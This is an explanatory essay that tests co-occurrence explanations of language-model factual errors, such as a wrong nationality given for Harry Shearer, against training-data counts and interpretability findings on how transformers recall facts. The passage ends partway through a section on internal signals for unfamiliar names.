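# Did co-occurrence explanations of language model errors survive later interpretability research?

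## What a co-occurrence explanation claims and how it can be tested inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing. The models make mistakes, such as giving the wrong birthplace for a famous person or describing a court case that never took place. A common explanation is that the model repeated words that often appear together in its training text. This is called a co-occurrence explanation, because two words co-occur when they appear near each other, usually within one passage or document. For years the evidence for it was mostly examples of bad output. Researchers can now compare it with counts from the training text and with measurements of what the network computes while it produces an answer.

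In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a popular version of the co-occurrence explanation. An AI-written biography had described the American actor Harry Shearer as British, and Marcus traced the error to how often words for entertainers appear beside words like "British". He claimed more broadly that models have learned which words predict which other words, and that this is "pretty much it". He added that models on their own may never be able to check their output reliably against a source such as Wikipedia.

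### Three claims in one explanation

That argument contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The data claim is that frequencies in the training text predict a model's errors. The mechanism claim, which is stronger, is that the model computes only associations between words. The limit claim is that a model therefore cannot do what its training text does not already contain. Marcus's wording is more guarded than the limit claim, since "may never" expresses doubt about reliability without claiming impossibility.

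The data claim can be true while the mechanism claim and the limit claim are both false. A pupil might learn long multiplication from an exercise book with many 2s and 5s but very few 7s and 8s, and then slip most often on 7 × 8. Someone could predict these mistakes by counting the digits in the book. But the pupil follows a procedure that counts of neighbouring digits don't describe, and can usually multiply 4,253 by 215 even though the book never included that product. A neural network could likewise have a general procedure whose steps are less reliable where it had few training examples.

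Critics have often inferred how a model works from how frequency affects its performance. In his 2022 essay *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, Marcus cited a finding that models like OpenAI's GPT-3 did arithmetic better on items that resembled their training text, and concluded that such models learn addition piecemeal and form no abstract notion of it. He may have been right about those models, but he didn't allow for the possibility that a model could, like a pupil, understand addition and still do better on familiar items.

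A model that works purely by association can still connect things that its training text hardly ever connects, so its mechanism is also weaker evidence of its limits than it seems. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Philip Resnik (2025) gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which writers rarely mention together but which both appear in texts containing the word "outnumbered". A method that only compresses co-occurrence counts can link the novel to the battle through that shared word, and longer chains of shared words yield more remote links.

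### From the company of words to stochastic parrots

The idea behind co-occurrence explanations comes from the linguistics of the 1950s. The American linguist Zellig Harris showed how usage alone could reveal that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" mean nearly the same thing, because they occur in almost identical surroundings, whereas "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. The British linguist J.R. Firth supplied the slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) reread both men and found that they held different theories, which the field usually cites as one. Harris wanted to describe language through relations among its forms. Firth counted the people, objects and events around an utterance as part of a word's company, so the modern complaint that a machine trained on text is missing the world outside the text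 owes more to Firth than to Harris.

Engineers built language models from word patterns that a computer could count. The mathematician Claude Shannon described an early language model in 1948, and later n-gram models predicted each word from the few words before it. Word2vec, a program released in 2013, learned to predict nearby words and in the process gave every word one fixed list of numbers, called a static word embedding. "Bank" gets the same list whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. The philosopher Lisa Titus (2024) stresses in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* that closeness between two such lists directly reflects similar placement in text and only indirectly reflects similar meaning. Because static embeddings don't process context, they later became a useful control in experiments on larger models.

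By 2020 the transformer, introduced in 2017, had become the field's dominant network design, and it does process context. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that the new models still could not learn meaning from expressions alone, because meaning is the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two stranded islanders, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with praise that followed similar messages before. It cannot help when a bear attacks and the islander begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks.

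Bender and Koller tried the bear prompt on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless advice, including a suggestion to take a stick and punch the bear. They attributed the output to activity words that tend to co-occur with bears and sticks. They also asked the model to complete "Three plus five equals", got answers including seven, six, ten and five, and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. This strong version of the limit claim was soon outdated. Two years later, the weakness Marcus cited in a very large model was that it reached at most 80% accuracy on three-digit problems.

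The octopus story has the same gap. Bender and Koller considered the objection that the octopus could read far more text, and replied that people keep producing new intents, so it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This reply works only if memorising pairs is the only method available to a text predictor, which is what the mechanism claim asserts. Their point about reference, that an octopus which has never seen a coconut could not pick one out of a pile, survives because it does not depend on that assumption.

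A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues popularized the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They knew that transformers take in far more context than n-gram models do, but they still denied that any communicative intent or model of the world lies behind the text. Researchers can look for a model of the world inside a network, but no measurement of the network will settle the question of intent, which is partly about speakers and accountability.

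The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the parrot label described models trained only to predict text, and that today's systems are trained further. This is a fair point about behaviour, but it doesn't show what either kind of model computes.

### What an n-gram count can and cannot explain

A token is a word or a piece of a word. In next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, its adjustable internal numbers, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity at stake is a conditional probability, written P(next word | previous words): how probable the next word is, given the words before it. An n-gram model estimates it by counting. Take a corpus of ten lines:

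1. the actor is british
2. the actor is british
3. the actor is british
4. the actor is american
5. the singer is american
6. the singer is american
7. the singer is british
8. the dog is tired
9. the dog is brown
10. the cat is tired

The words "actor is" occur four times, and "british" follows three times, so the estimate of P(british | actor is) is 3/4. After "singer is", the estimates are 2/3 for "american" and 1/3 for "british". But "is" alone occurs ten times, with "british" after it four times and "american" three times, so a model that uses only the last word will make a co-occurrence error and predict "british" for the singer. "The plumber is" leads to another such error. The word "plumber" isn't in the corpus, so the two-word count is zero, and a standard remedy called back-off uses the shorter context, which again predicts "british".

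Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, applied counts of this kind to real models. They took more than 1,400 snapshots of language models in training, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and recorded the probability that each snapshot assigned to over 110,000 words in natural sentences absent from the training data. They then tried to predict those probabilities from each word's frequency, its probability after the preceding four words, and its similarity to its context according to static embeddings. Early in training, the three measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share later fell, most for the largest models, but remained at least half.

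This strongly supports something close to the data claim, although the study covers all predictions, not only errors. The largest models' predictions diverged from the simple predictors during the same phase in which these models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that more complex cues had begun to influence the predictions.

A closer match can still leave the mechanism unknown. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built families of rules that keep some words of the context, drop others and treat others as wildcards. The best rule agreed with the model's top prediction 79% of the time for a model trained on simple children's stories and 68% of the time for Wikipedia. But Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted, and says that this describes the predictions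 without explaining them. Explaining them would require specifying in advance which rule applies when. The network could select rules by simple association or by something much richer, and the agreement rate can't show which.

### Learned from statistics, or limited to associations

Against arguments that a transformer does some richer computation, defenders of the mechanism claim can reasonably reply that a model trained on text has no other source of information. Training adjusts every weight to make that text more probable, so whatever the model computes, it learned from statistics about which words occur where. On this view, "reasoning" and "world model" are only grander names for correlations. Titus argues similarly that, because such models are designed for predictive accuracy, the better hypothesis is that they reflect the meaning in human text without using meaning in their own processing.

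The premise is largely correct for this stage of training, but it concerns where a computation came from, while the mechanism claim concerns what the computation is. Training sets a target for the output without dictating the method. Suppose a developer trains a network on half of the 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers. The network could store a table of the sums it saw, or it could acquire a routine that adds digits and carries. Either way, it would answer every training example correctly and would have "learned from statistics". The two methods would differ on the other half of the sums, where the table has no entries but the routine still works.

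Resnik makes a general argument from probability. The text people write depends on hidden structure, such as syntax, knowledge of physical objects, and prejudice. A model that approximates text as closely as current models do would very probably capture some of that structure, and Resnik would find it "shocking" if it did not. The argument carries some weight because Resnik is not an enthusiast for these models and uses the same reasoning to conclude that harmful biases come with their design. But the argument is only about what is likely, so finding out what a given model does requires looking inside it.

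### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers that depends only on that token. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the model resembles older static embeddings at this point. A stack of layers then updates the lists step by step, and the model converts the final list at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which change with each text, while its weights stay fixed after training.

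Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers do the rewriting. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and calculates how much to copy from each position anew for each text. Some heads, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If a prompt introduces an invented person called Zorvil Quenmar and later repeats "Zorvil", such a head can supply "Quenmar", even though the pair appears in no training corpus. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, transforming the information gathered there and helping to recall facts. For example, after attention heads have brought "Eiffel" and "Tower" together, MLP layers can help add the information that the tower is in Paris.

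### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes one built by Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT. Jin trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot, together with the programs' inputs and outputs, and used a probe to read from the activations which way the robot was facing. An accurate probe would not have been enough to show that the model tracked the robot, because the probe is also trained and might have learned to compute the direction itself. Jin therefore changed the meanings of the robot's commands and checked whether the probe could adapt. A probe that computed the direction itself should have adapted, but this one did not, which implies that the language model had been tracking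 the robot.

The result counts against the mechanism claim for that small model. It does not refute Bender and Koller's argument about form, since they had conceded that programs paired with inputs and outputs carry some information about meaning. Like any probing result, it also doesn't establish that the model uses the information found in its activations. For example, activations may carry the number of letters in a word through every layer without affecting the output.

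To show that a model uses the information, researchers need to remove, change or transplant activations and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the robot's case, one could run the model on a program that leaves the robot facing north, replace the activations for direction with those from a program that leaves it facing east, and check whether the next command suits a robot facing east. A good experiment also makes an equally large change to irrelevant activations, because any damage will often change a network's output. A null result is harder to interpret, since other components may hold a second copy of the information.

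Both methods require researchers to guess what to look for. A sparse autoencoder reduces this need. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, with only a few active at a time. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular city or a programming error. Researchers infer a feature's label from the texts that activate it, and they have to confirm the label by turning the feature up or down.

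An attribution graph traces which features contributed to which others, and finally to the output, for one prompt. Researchers usually build it using a more readable substitute for parts of the original network, and this substitute may leave out some of the computation. The graph is therefore a detailed hypothesis about how the model produced a single answer, and researchers can test it by intervening on the original model.

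Evidence of this sort can replace a co-occurrence explanation with a different one. The Communications of the ACM article reports work by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. Models readily identified Stevie Wonder in their earlier layers, but wrong answers arose when that result reached the later steps too slowly. Word counts alone would not reveal this routing failure. In another case, a model trained on New York taxi journeys had formed a street map in which some connections do not exist, and it produced impossible routes once the prompt included closures. Its mistakes came from this partly false map, which is still more than a list of associations.

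The same tools can also find plain association. Michaelov and colleagues cite research that located circuits for two-word sequences in transformers, which persist throughout training even as they become less distinct. Critics of the mechanism claim can accept that such circuits exist, because the claim is that a model contains nothing else. Finding more of these circuits could not prove that claim, but a single well-controlled intervention that shows another kind of computation refutes it for that model and that task.

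## A wrong nationality for a person the model knows

The faulty biography of Harry Shearer came from Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries that a language model writes for web searches. The overview was right that Shearer voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in the comedy film *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it named that character David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and it described Shearer as a British actor, although he was born and raised in Los Angeles.

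Marcus compares the output to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks of a ready-made text. Here the text is roughly "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]". Shearer and Spinal Tap appear together often enough for the model to fill in the last blank correctly. Marcus attributes the error in the nationality blank to words for entertainers.

Nobody has traced this error. Google doesn't publish the model's weights or training text. An overview also draws on web pages that the search engine finds, so a misread page could have caused the error. Researchers can only test the co-occurrence explanation indirectly, on open models that make similar errors.

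The error could have come from "British" co-occurring with Shearer's profession, as Marcus supposes, or with his name, because Spinal Tap is a fictional English band and articles about its cast often mention Britain. The profession is the less likely explanation, since English-language text probably mentions more American actors than British ones, and a model relying on the word "actor" alone should have guessed "American".

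### How well frequencies predict factual errors

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, measured both kinds of co-occurrence. They gave models sentences with a blank, such as "Barack Obama was born in ___", and considered three shortcuts:

- **Exact match:** the model repeats the answer from a sentence that it saw word for word in training.
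- **Pattern-object co-occurrence:** the model picks the place that most often goes with "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.
- **Subject-object co-occurrence:** the model picks the place that most often shares a sentence with "Barack Obama", which is Chicago in their illustration, and ignores the word "born".

A plain correlation would not show that a model uses a shortcut, because the most frequent answer is often also the correct one. The obvious experiment is to alter the training text and train the model again, but this was too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a graph of their assumptions about what influences what, and used it to work out which variables they had to hold constant. The estimate then has this form:

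P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over all values z

For the subject-object shortcut, X is whether a word is the subject's most frequent companion, Y is whether the model predicts that word, and Z is how often the two occur together, sorted into five bins. The formula compares words within each bin, where co-occurrence counts are similar, and then averages over the bins. The test paired each top companion with the runner-up for the same subject and sentence. It also included "anti-patterns" such as "[X] was constructed outside of [Y]", where the brackets mark the subject and object, to detect whether a model predicts from the subject alone.

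Being the subject's top companion made a word 18.5 percentage points more likely to be predicted by BERT-base, a 2018 model that fills in blanks. The effect was 12.4 points for the pattern-object shortcut and 3.0 for exact match. A model that always took the shortcut would score 100, and one that always answered correctly would score close to zero. Results were similar for most of the 32 models, but one that the team trained itself showed a larger effect for the pattern (16.6 points) than for the subject (5.8).

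The effects behind these averages varied widely between relations. Across 25 versions of BERT, the subject-object effect was 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for birthplaces. For country of citizenship, the relation closest to the Shearer error, the pattern-object effect was 0.02 points, so these models had almost no tendency to name whichever country most often follows a phrase about citizenship. This is some evidence against the cause Marcus proposed, but it isn't a direct test, because the patterns expressed citizenship and did not contain words like "actor". The method also depends on an assumption nobody can check, that the graph leaves out no important common cause.

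Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, studied errors in text that a model writes freely. They used OLMo-7B, whose developers publish its training corpus, Dolma. In one example, which resembles the Shearer case, the prompt described a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". The model continued with Elton John, who is English, instead of Elvis Crespo, who would have been correct. When the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, Elton John became even more likely, presumably because he composed songs for that film.

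For each false phrase, Sun and colleagues searched the prompt for the set of tokens that triggered it most strongly. The tokens had to stay in order but could have gaps between them. The strength of a trigger is

Ψ = log [ P(false phrase in output | trigger in prompt) / P(false phrase in output) ]

so a trigger that makes no difference scores zero. They then kept the trigger, replaced the rest of the prompt with random tokens or unrelated sentences, and counted how often the false phrase came back. With half of each prompt kept, it came back 42.5% of the time in OLMo, against 27.5% for triggers found with the best rival method. GPT-4o, asked to summarise a preprint from its web address, described a famous 2014 paper called "Adam" instead. It went on doing so when little more than fragments of the address remained.

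Finally, they measured what share of the Dolma documents containing a trigger also contain the false phrase. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the phrase came back, so a straight line through the data would explain about half of the variation. That is a strong result for a measure based only on counts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, went further by controlling the training text. They trained models from scratch on two kinds of artificial statement, one common and one rarer, which shared most of their words but differed in a short distinguishing part. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains the rarer kind's distinguishing part but the model gives the common kind's answer. In one of their examples from ordinary language, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" influences the answer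 more than "singer" does.

Their measure R is the rate at which the model gives the common answer where it is wrong, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer where it is right. If the corpus has m common statements for every n rare ones, and P = m/n, then

R = α · log(P / P₀)

Here α is the steepness of the line and P₀ is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in the imbalance adds the same amount to R. With invented values of α = 0.2, P₀ = 1 and logarithms to base ten, R would be 0.2 at a ratio of 10:1 and 0.4 at 100:1. The line fitted ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, but it can't hold at every ratio, because R can't rise above about 1 once the model has learned the common statements well.

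Formulas of the same shape also held for model size and for the length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part. Larger models overshadowed more. The relative length is 7 for "A famous singer in North Korea is", because only one of its seven words is distinctive. The team used the fitted lines to predict error rates in existing models that they had trained further on made-up facts in ordinary language, and the predictions were off by 8.0% on average.

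Every statement in the artificial corpora was consistent with the others, so bad data can't explain the errors. The models had also been trained on the rarer statements, so these errors differ from those about people who hardly appear in the training text. If the Shearer error is of the same type, the model was trained on text stating that he is American, but something more frequent in the training text led it to the wrong answer.

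### From a name to a nationality

Co-occurrence counts can't show how a model arrives at the word it outputs. To study this, researchers have looked at how models recall facts correctly.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answers "Seattle" as normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives that answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a single internal activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

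Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that position, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. So an important part of recall happens while the model processes the name, before it reaches the words that specify which fact to recall.

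Meng and colleagues proposed that a middle MLP layer works like a store of keys and values, in which the pattern for a subject (the key) retrieves facts about it (the value). They tested this by writing new facts into the weights, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their editing method replaces the layer's weight matrix W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where k is the key for the Space Needle, C describes how keys usually vary, and Λ is chosen so that k now retrieves the new value. Other keys are disturbed as little as possible. On a standard test with 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2%.

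*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that the success of these edits doesn't prove the facts were stored in that layer. The paper found that edits could work better in layers other than those that tracing had picked out. A successful edit at one place therefore does not establish that the place was necessary, or that it was the best one to edit.

The location also differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLP layers mattered most in the GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers mattered most in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. We therefore can't safely assume which part of Google's model holds Shearer's nationality. The case against the mechanism claim doesn't require that answer, because it depends on what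 the parts do together.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the name to the answer. They used about 1,200 questions for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly, and blocked connections between positions to see which ones the answer needed. They found three steps:

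1. **The model enriches the subject.** As the name passes through the early layers, its activations come to encode many related words. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 strongest words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject.
2. **The relation reaches the last position.** Information from the rest of the sentence, such as "is owned by", arrives there before information about the subject does. Blocking it lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%.
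3. **Attention extracts the answer.** In the middle and upper layers, the last position draws on the enriched subject. Blocking this connection lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

When Geva and colleagues averaged the static embeddings of the name's tokens in GPT-2, only 4.1% of the strongest words were related to the subject. Most of the enrichment therefore comes from later processing. Switching off a run of early MLP layers reduced the enrichment by about 88%.

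The enriched subject looks much like a list of co-occurring words. For "Iron Man" it included Marvel, suit, armor and Stark. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's list had Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. A wrong country can evidently appear among the right associations, and "British" could have entered Shearer's list the same way, through Spinal Tap.

But when words were ranked by the subject's activations just before extraction, the correct answer came about 1,000th on average. Attention then moved it to first place. A model that used only the words most closely associated with the subject would have given a different answer in most of these cases, so the question must also help to select the fact.

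### A sum that comes out British

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several components contribute to this selection in Pythia-2.8B, another open model, which makes it more complicated than a table lookup. Each component adds to the scores, called logits, of possible next words, and the word with the highest total is the model's top prediction.

Some attention heads respond only to the subject. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond only to the relation, so after "is in the country of" they raise the scores of many countries at once. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of words of the right type. None of these contributions is reliable alone, but the correct answer usually scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise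 its score.

In a toy example of how such a sum can go wrong, the model is prompted for Shearer's nationality. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out mixed heads.

| Contribution | American | British | Simpsons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| MLP layers | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3.3** | **3.5** | **1.6** |

The logit for "British" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "American". The exponential of this difference gives the ratio of their probabilities, so "British" is e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as likely. The model retrieves something true about Shearer, but its effect is too weak to overcome a general push towards "British".

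If the model recalled Shearer better, and the subject heads added 3.0 to "American" and 3.6 to "Simpsons", the totals would be 5.3 for "American", 3.5 for "British" and 3.6 for "Simpsons". "American" would then be about six times as likely as "British", although the subject heads alone would favor "Simpsons" and the other two contributions would still favor "British".

The general push in the table is close to what Marcus describes, and relation heads do favour some answers over others similarly for every subject. But the same wrong output could arise if the subject heads themselves boosted "British" because of Spinal Tap. Telling these two errors apart would require measurements inside the model. Chughtai and colleagues also studied only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten, so applying their findings to a wrong answer is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is modest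 because they often saw incorrect words ranked high in the output, both other facts about the subject and other answers to the question.

### Frequent pairs and general rules

If recall were only a collection of separate word pairs, the link between France and Paris would have nothing to do with the link between Japan and Tokyo. A linear relational embedding tests whether one rule covers both. It approximates everything that the model does between the subject and the answer with a single equation:

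o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the list of numbers that represents the subject in a middle layer, and o is the list that the model converts into its answer. The matrix W and the offset b are the same for every subject in the relation. Researchers estimate them from a few examples by measuring how small changes in s alter o. They can then use the equation to edit s, for instance by changing the activations for Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed.

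Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when such rules form. They started with 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, and excluded one because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For two OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same stretch of training text. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with its causality score. Counts of subjects alone and answers alone correlated less strongly, at 0.66 and 0.59.

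Causality scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether the model reached that count early or late in training. Larger models seemed to need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to be sure.

This is some of the best evidence for the data claim, but frequent co-occurrence went together with a linear rule that covers a whole relation, and the researchers could use that rule to change the model's answers. A defender of the co-occurrence explanation can fairly reply that static embeddings have linear structure too. In word2vec, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Spain" gives a vector near "Madrid", and frequency affects which relations have this structure. So a linear rule is more than a list of pairs, but a method that compresses co-occurrence counts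 can still produce one.

Models also recall some facts without such a rule. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples, but the causality score was only 44%, and the average star and constellation had occurred together only about 21 times. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

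A question that requires two facts in sequence is a harder test of the mechanism claim. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct answer, Austin, often appears in the same texts as Dallas, so a single learned association could produce it, and the output alone would look the same as if the model had used both facts.

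The researchers found that the model first represented "Texas", which the prompt doesn't mention, and used it to arrive at "Austin". They could also manipulate this intermediate step, which wouldn't exist if the model had only a direct link from Dallas to Austin. A direct link may still contribute, since several routes can add to the same answer, but it can't be all that the model computes.

One could still call each step an association, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, the philosopher Pierre Beckmann (2026) argues that recalling a fact does mean retrieving a stored association, and that the association may be false. In the simplest case, one weight could link "Michael Jordan" to "basketball player". But the model first has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of the person, and the stored facts are attached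 to that representation rather than to either word.

Much of Marcus's explanation still holds. Frequencies in the training text do predict many factual errors, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced such errors by changing the frequencies. His specific diagnosis, that "British" came with words for entertainers, is possible but has little direct support, and Shearer's link to a fictional English band is at least as likely a cause. His claim about the mechanism fails for the models whose internals researchers have studied. These models build a representation of a person or place from its name and use the question to select from what they have stored about it, whereas Marcus wrote that language models don't know who Harry Shearer is. A model that does this can still get the nationality wrong.

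## An invented biography for a person the model does not know

Harry Shearer is famous, and many texts mention his nationality. Other false biographies concern people who appear rarely or never in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of their lead author, the OpenAI computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. Every title was plausible for a specialist in machine learning, but all the titles and years were wrong.

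According to the co-occurrence explanation, a model that lacks a fact produces likely words instead. This describes these answers well, since the titles consisted of phrases common in Kalai's field, such as "online algorithms". But it doesn't explain why the models lacked the fact, or why they gave an answer instead of responding "I don't know".

### Which facts a model can recall

Early evidence suggested that models make more errors about rarely mentioned subjects. As Smith, Shock and colleagues recount in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention the person or thing it asks about. Mallen and colleagues found that models could rely on memory only for popular subjects and needed to look up the rest.

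In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B for 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages and counted the documents in its training corpus that contained both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

Individual facts are harder to predict than this figure suggests. For English, the most accurate rule predicted that the model would recall a fact if it appeared in at least 108 documents and fail otherwise. This was right for 82% of the facts, but the model recalled about 80% of them, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. The model also recalled some facts in Catalan or Turkish that rarely appeared in those languages, mostly because they were common in English. This transfer was limited and mainly involved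 names, which languages with the same alphabet often spell alike.

The size of the model matters too. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references, and each model received a score between 0 and 1 for every topic. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, the scores roughly followed this curve:

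quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. For a model with 8 billion weights, it gives 0.25 on the topic with a million works.

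Size accounted for 42% of the variance in the scores and topic frequency for a further 18%. Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training text, so they used S as a stand-in for the true frequency and could not vary that frequency to test for cause and effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that counts alone determine what a model can recall. The team suggests that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts interfere with one another, and the interference obscures rare facts first. A larger network has more directions and therefore less interference. The data fit this account but don't rule out others.

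The weakest models came closest to filling gaps with likely words. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. But models of every size also cited some real papers with a detail wrong, which suggests partial recall more than invention.

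### Birthdays that appear once

Some facts, such as Kalai's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues proved a minimum error rate on such facts for base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. Roughly, the share of these facts that a base model gets wrong is at least the share that appears exactly once in its training text.

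Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them, or 20%, concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain. If a model picks a date at random for these people, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong about each one. If it also reproduces every birthday in the corpus correctly, it will be wrong in 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all further statements.

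The exact theorem allows for some slack:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share seen once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. It is usually small after the first stage of training. If δ is zero, the example gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model would get at least 18% of the birthdays wrong.

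The number of facts that appear only once in the corpus indicates how many other facts it leaves out. The errors need not concern the people who appear once, since the model may reproduce their birthdays correctly.

This is a strong argument for the data claim, because a count of the training text predicts a minimum error rate. It doesn't support the mechanism claim, because the proof doesn't rely on next-word prediction or any property of transformers. It would apply equally to a system that didn't know people's birthdays but understood everything else deeply.

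It doesn't support the limit claim either. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and Kalai and colleagues state that such errors are inevitable only for base models. To avoid them, a model must depart from the probabilities in its training text, and developers can train it further to do so.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

A model that declines only the questions it can't answer needs some internal signal that separates people it knows about from people it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

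They found features active almost only on known names and others active almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

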